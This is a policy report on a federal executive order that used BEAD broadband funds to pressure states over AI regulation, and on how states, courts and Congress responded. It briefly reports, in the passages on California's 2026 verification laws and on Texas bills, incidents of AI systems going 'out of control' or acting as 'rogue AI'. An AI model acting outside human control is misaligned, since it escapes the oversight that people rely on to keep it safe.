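The BEAD statute lets NTIA refuse some uses of the money. The agency reviews whether a state's proposed uses are eligible, in the public interest and consistent with the purposes of the infrastructure law. Some non-deployment uses may also need its approval under a catch-all category for anything it finds necessary to the programme's goals. NTIA could therefore probably refuse to fund a cybersecurity course, for example. It is much harder to find a power to fund that course in another state but refuse it in California because California regulates AI developers. In a letter to Roth on 10 March, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) called withholding money on that basis "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, which is when the executive refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

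NTIA could try two broader provisions. The award terms that NTIA (2025) issued in November allow it to end a grant that no longer serves "agency priorities", but only "to the extent authorized by law", so it would still need authority under the statute. The statute also lets NTIA issue guidance needed to make BEAD projects "timely and effective". To use that power here, the agency would have to show that state AI laws interfere with broadband projects.

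The order required NTIA's notice to describe how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that depend on them, as quoted in Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states*. The most plausible version of this argument is about demand. A rural network is expensive to build, and the provider recovers its costs only if enough households subscribe. If AI services give people a reason to buy faster connections, a state law that keeps those services away could leave the provider with fewer customers.

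Bullock found the link between AI laws and broadband hard to take seriously, and could not think of a realistic case in which transparency rules for AI companies would significantly affect network construction. The demand argument does little to strengthen the link. A family in rural California is unlikely to cancel its internet service because SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. The argument would be stronger against a law that drove popular AI services out of a state, but NTIA would then need evidence about that particular law, not just a general complaint about fragmentation.

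The Constitution also limits the conditions that Congress can attach to grants. The Supreme Court lets Congress use grant conditions to get states to do things it could not order them to do directly. But Congress must state the conditions clearly, they must relate to the purpose of the grant, and they must not be so severe that states have no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which made up over 10% of an average state's budget.

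The states would have a good case on clarity. They joined BEAD years before the order, and nothing in the 2021 broadband law indicated that regulating AI could cost them money. A published list would show each state which laws put its money at risk, but that notice would still come after the states had joined. The Court has been lenient on relatedness. It accepted the drinking-age condition because young people drove across state lines to drink, which made the roads less safe, but the link between SB 53 and rural internet service is much weaker.

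Coercion looks like the states' weakest argument, although Bullock thought it at least arguable. California's $440 million is a one-time sum, and the state's annual budget is over $300 billion. The loss would matter more to a small rural state, but it would still be far smaller than the loss threatened in the Medicaid case.

The states' best argument may be that Congress never imposed this condition. In June 2025, the Senate considered a budget bill that would have tied some BEAD money to a pause on state AI regulation. Bullock noted that even the final drafts put at risk only the BEAD money of states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding. Congress dropped the provision. The order threatened the existing non-deployment funds of every listed state, though no statute imposed the condition.

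A recent case about transport grants supports the states. The Department of Transportation had tried to require grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island held that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on spending. An appeal was still possible when Bullock wrote in December 2025.

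But BEAD cases would be harder to win because Congress shielded NTIA's decisions from much of the usual court review. The statute exempts them from the general law on agency procedure, so states lose the usual way to argue that a decision was arbitrary. Bullock explained that in suits under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that standard by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock thought states would have "at least a decent chance". That seems fair, and perhaps a little cautious, if a court reached the question of NTIA's authority, though a state that won could still wait years for its money.

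### The conditions NTIA did impose

NTIA had already used BEAD money against another kind of state law. Under Condition 50 of the November 2025 award terms, a state must stop enforcing rules on the rates or terms of broadband service against internet providers that receive BEAD money. It must also stop enforcing net neutrality and similar rules against them, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging for faster delivery. The condition covers a provider's service across the whole state, including places that BEAD doesn't fund.

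In the award terms, NTIA argued that such rules raise costs and deter investment, and that a provider weakened by them in one part of a state might default on its BEAD projects in another. It also argued that letting states regulate broadband rates would contradict Congress's intent, because Congress had forbidden NTIA to do so. This second argument is weak, since a limit on a federal agency is little evidence of what states may do. But the argument about costs concerns the same companies and service that BEAD pays for. Unlike a cap on a provider's prices, a duty on AI developers to report safety incidents does not directly affect the provider's revenue.

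Condition 50 also works without a list because the document each state signs describes the forbidden laws by type, so the state can see which of its rules are at risk. NTIA also requires states to copy the promise word for word into their contracts with providers, which gives each provider its own enforceable right, according to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026).

California was the last state to accept its construction money, and it tried to do so without accepting this condition. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026), a law professor at Stanford, urged the governor to challenge the condition in court before accepting the award. In January, California's utilities regulator had approved Verizon's takeover of Frontier but required the merged company to offer low-income households internet service for $20 a month. An estimated 5.8 million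 households qualify. Because Verizon and Frontier are due to receive $173 million from BEAD, accepting the condition would prevent the state from enforcing that requirement for 14 years, by van Schewick's count.

On 2 November 2026, California's utility regulator wrote to Commerce that it was taking the $1.4 billion but was not agreeing to neglect its legal duties. It would sign contracts with providers only if the two sides resolved their disagreements, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). NTIA replied that the award terms "constitute the entire agreement", and van Schewick commented that the letter preserved California's legal arguments without changing those terms. On 5 November, Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reported that the administration was giving the state's concerns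 little weight.

The contracts may force NTIA and California to confront their dispute. NTIA says the contracts must contain the promise, and California says it won't sign them until the dispute is resolved. The state has therefore accepted $1.4 billion that it may be unable to pass on to the companies that would build the networks. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reported that the project would bring internet access to 270,000 people, but also cited an estimate by the advocacy group Public Knowledge that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

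### Did the threat change any AI laws?

Many of the people asking for the leftover money wanted it released regardless of AI policy. In December 2025, around the time of the order, about 160 state legislators from both parties asked Commerce to let states have their full shares. In Congress, Democrats attacked the AI condition directly. Richard Hudson, the Republican who chaired the June hearing, pressed Roth about the delay and suggested using some of the money to upgrade 911 call systems.

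There is no public account of a state dropping or weakening an AI bill to protect its BEAD money. Colorado's repeal followed a long local dispute. California legislators defended their AI laws in a letter reported by GovTech and offered to help write federal ones.

Legislators may have quietly avoided some bills, which would be hard to detect. Bullock expected the threat to work best in smaller conservative states, which need the money more and have less political reason to fight the administration. But Commerce gave even those states little reason to act, because it held back the guidance from every state, including those that had never passed an AI law. Repealing a law would not have brought a state its money any sooner. The broadband consultant Doug Dawson, quoted by Telecompetitor, also pointed out that the state offices that handle BEAD money cannot change AI laws, so legislatures would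 have to act.

A more specific threat does seem to have worked in 2025, against a California bill on affordable broadband. Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California* reports that the bill's sponsor, a legislator named Boerner, withdrew it after NTIA confirmed on a call that regulating rates would disqualify a state from BEAD. Experts quoted in Community Networks' *Experts* doubted that NTIA had the authority to do this. But Boerner knew which bill put $1.86 billion at risk, and withdrew it without waiting for a court to decide.

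## How states, advocates and Congress responded

States continued to pass AI laws after Trump signed the order, though fewer states did so in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Members of Congress proposed several ways to override state AI laws, but none had become law by late November 2026.

### Arguments for a single set of rules

Supporters of the order often cited the number of state bills. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained that the states were "going in fifty different directions" and pointed to 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), Trump argued that making businesses comply with many states' laws threatened America's lead over other countries. The venture capital firm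 Andreessen Horowitz had urged Trump to restrict state AI laws and celebrated the signing.

In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, objected less to any single rule than to the differences among states' rules, since a company with users in a dozen states may have a dozen sets of obligations. A small company has to pay for the same legal advice as a large one but has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, accepted that states were addressing legitimate concerns but warned of "unnecessary compliance burdens" and called for a consistent national approach, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The free-market Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not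 Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) added that legislators had barely had time to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology.

These are better arguments for a federal statute than for the order, since Engine's start-up would still have to comply with every state law the courts did not strike down.

The number of bills also exaggerates the problem. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, replied to Sacks that states had enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills they considered in 2025, and that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Even 26 laws could be expensive to follow if they conflicted, but many state AI laws resemble each other. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in its *Weekly Updates* in June 2026 that twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance.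 The laws generally require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond to signs of suicidal thinking and protect minors. An operator could often comply everywhere by following the strictest version. That works less well for age checks, which only some states want, because an operator may not want to ask every adult in the country for identification.

### Arguments against the order

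Officials of both parties objected to federal preemption before Trump signed the executive order. On 25 November 2025, 36 state attorneys general sent congressional leaders a letter urging them to reject legislation that would impose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's release *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had also objected to executive action. Its president, Illinois Democrat Marcus Evans, and president-elect, Montana Republican Barry Usher, called for "partnership, not preemption" and said that federal efforts disregarded bipartisan work in the states, according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote on X a few days before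 the signing that Congress could preempt state legislation but an executive order could not.

Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made the same legal point. He wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is right, but a state could still give up a law under pressure from lawsuits or the threat of losing grants.

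Civil liberties and consumer groups worried about what rules would remain if states could not regulate AI. They saw a ban on state rules as a favor to large AI companies that already had little oversight, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Their objection is strong against the order, which would remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones, but weaker against a statute that imposed comparable duties on the same companies.

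### Did the threat slow the states?

The best evidence of a slowdown is a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Its director, Babwah Brennen (2026), found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell by about 10%, and the number of states enacting them by about 26%.

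Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every other year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. 2026 was an off year for all four, so they could account for up to four of the missing ten. Texas and Montana had been among the five states that enacted the most AI laws in 2025, according to The Markup. Some other states hold more limited sessions in even-numbered years. New Mexico's lasts at most 30 days and is largely restricted to the budget unless the governor adds other subjects (Niparko, *AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

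Governors were also resisting broad AI bills before the order. ABC News reported that legislators had retreated from wide-ranging proposals, including some on bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked them. Connecticut's legislature, facing a sceptical governor, failed to pass a comprehensive law in two successive sessions before passing a narrower one in 2026. But vetoes explain why the laws became narrower better than they explain why fewer states passed any, because a state drops out of the count only if none of its AI bills becomes law.

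If the broadband threat had been decisive, the states with the most money at risk should have been the most cautious about passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen found that states without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, against $742 million for states with one. However, much of that gap came from California, which was counted among the states without a law but enacted AI laws in September. Moving it to the other group changes the averages to about $874 million for states without a law and $780 million for states with one. Babwah Brennen's article reverses these last two figures. Total BEAD funding is also a crude measure of the money at risk, since the order threatened only the non-deployment funds. Party control made little difference either, as 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

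Evidence that the broadband threat changed state legislation is lacking, though Virginia is a partial exception. In March 2026, MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reported that the threat had led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that session, though its public summary did not name any bill. It also named Florida and Utah among the states where the White House had directly pressured Republicans.

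By 11 September, MultiState had concluded that federal threats "proved ineffective", partly because Commerce had kept missing its deadlines. But it also blamed federal pressure and industry opposition for a stall in state regulation early in the year. These claims could both be true, because the threat was more credible early in the year. In January, a Virginia legislator had good reason to expect a list within weeks and could not know how Commerce would use it. By summer, the deadline had passed without any state losing money. The order probably deterred some bills in early 2026, but the national figures do not show a large effect.

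The order may have had more influence on which subjects legislators chose. In 2025, only California and New York passed companion-chatbot laws. In the first half of 2026, according to Babwah Brennen, six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled ones passed such laws or similar ones. Babwah Brennen suggested that the order's exemptions for child safety and data centres had reassured legislators. Those exemptions apply only to the proposed federal statute, but the White House had also said it would not target state laws protecting children and consumers. But reports linking chatbots to suicides gave both parties a reason to act regardless of the order.

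### Why the totals differ

Other organisations counted very different numbers of laws. For 2025, MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* examined 136 laws. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) put that year's total at roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*. For 2026, Niparko reported that NCSL had counted 1,539 bills and 280 enactments.

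| Source of the count | Period | Laws enacted | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babwah Brennen | To 1 July 2025 | 121 | 39 |
| Babwah Brennen | All of 2025 | 159 | 46 |
| MultiState | 2025 | 136 | Not given |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | About 100 | 38 |
| Transparency Coalition, via The Markup | 2025 | More than 70 | 27 |
| Babwah Brennen | To 1 July 2026 | 109 | 29 |
| NCSL, via Niparko | 2026, reported in November | 280 | Not given |

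Timing explains only some of the gap between 109 and 280. California's legislature passed fewer than half of the 96 AI bills it considered in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign them. Even if Newsom had signed 47, the most that could have passed, and NCSL had included the 28 data-centre laws that Babwah Brennen counted separately, the total would have been 184. To reach 280, other states would have had to enact almost 100 more in under five months. Babwah Brennen counted only 38 new AI laws nationwide in the whole second half of 2025.

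NCSL therefore probably used a broader definition. MultiState notes that most state AI laws either place no duties on companies or do little, such as setting up a study committee or guidelines for schools. A count that includes all these laws will be much larger than one limited to regulation. Determining whether states slowed down would require comparing the 280 enactments with an NCSL count for 2025 made in the same way.

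State legislators introduced considerably more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, when the total was just over 1,000, according to the Free State Foundation, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that bills had increased, including those from Republicans. The order didn't stop legislators from proposing AI laws, though introducing a bill takes very little effort.

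### The frontier AI laws

The administration has consistently opposed state regulation of the most capable models, according to Babwah Brennen, so the threat was likely to affect laws regulating those models. Three states now have such laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Similar transparency duties, plus yearly independent audits from January 2028 |
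| When it became law | September 2025, before the order | December 2025, after the order; amended in 2026 | By 3 August 2026, after the order |
| Federal lawsuit against it | None known, December 2026 | None known, December 2026 | None known, December 2026 |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after Trump signed the order. Legislators then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed the amending act as enacted by 3 August. Those changes are weak evidence of federal pressure, because New York governors often sign bills on condition that the legislature amends them afterwards.

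Illinois is the clearest example of a state legislating despite the order. Legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, with Republican votes, five months after the order. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press. The law goes further than those in California and New York, which require developers to publish their safety policies. Illinois will also require developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow those policies.

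In September 2026, California passed two laws to set up independent organisations that verify AI systems and to require AI auditors to register by 2029, according to MultiState. Newsom also moved the deadline for the verification framework up to May 2027. MultiState linked these moves to incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control, which seem to have influenced California more than the order did.

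The frontier laws also weaken the complaint that companies must follow 50 sets of rules, at least for the largest developers. California usually gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a company that meets New York's 72-hour limit will normally meet California's too. The exception is when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, which California requires developers to report within 24 hours. OpenAI dropped its opposition to the Illinois bill and endorsed it as part of a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws until they amount to a national standard. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reported that technology lobbyists more generally were giving up on blocking state laws and asking for consistent ones instead.

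The federal government is not known to have sued over any of the three laws. MultiState wrote on 11 September that the administration had filed no lawsuits, which is correct only if you don't count the Justice Department's support for xAI in Colorado and Minnesota. The administration could still challenge the laws, particularly the safety frameworks as compelled speech. But Babwah Brennen noted that it had itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds. Its lawyers would therefore find it awkward to argue that these models need no oversight, though they could more easily argue that the oversight should be federal.

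### Preemption through Congress

Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that Senator Ted Cruz had tried to add to the budget bill, as Jung recounted in the Washington Legal Foundation commentary. The original House version would have lasted ten years. The Markup reported that the moratorium failed partly because of concern for a Tennessee law that protects musicians and for state laws against child sexual abuse material. In December 2025 House leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

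The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The framework also covered child safety, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship, and House Republican leaders quickly endorsed it, according to Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* (2026). EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft the same month, which would have overridden state laws that conflicted with it.

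On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower deal in a draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their laws on how people deploy or use AI. The draft would therefore probably have left most chatbot laws in place, along with the rules for a Colorado hospital that ranks job applicants, but suspended much of the three frontier laws. If Congress had passed it that summer, Illinois could not have required its first audits until mid-2029.

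A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced any attempt to preempt the states. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity "in favor of preserving state authority".

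Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep a law that protects people more than the federal one. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if the federal law had none. Floor preemption would meet much of the states' objection but give up much of the uniformity that Sacks and the industry wanted. It could also be hard to apply if a state demanded faster incident reports than Congress but weaker audits, because someone would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

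### After the November elections

The elections on 3 November made broad preemption much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new members take office in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders opposed one to protect their own jurisdictions.

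Democrats will not be able to pass a strict federal law alone either. They are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed in both chambers to override a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that there is an opening for light regulation that both Trump and Congress could accept. That is possible, but the two sides would still have to agree on what states may do, and disagreement over that has held up every bill so far.

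The new majorities will be able to question Commerce Department officials under subpoena. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that the department would face close scrutiny, mainly over exports of AI chips to China. Committees could also ask what happened to the list.

In the states, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which gives them more officials who could defend state AI laws in court. MultiState expects stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland. By 20 November, Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI-related bills for the session that starts on 12 January 2027, including proposals on safety oversight and reporting rogue AI incidents. Texas held no regular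 session in 2026, so the number of states that enact AI laws may well rise in 2027 for reasons unrelated to the order.
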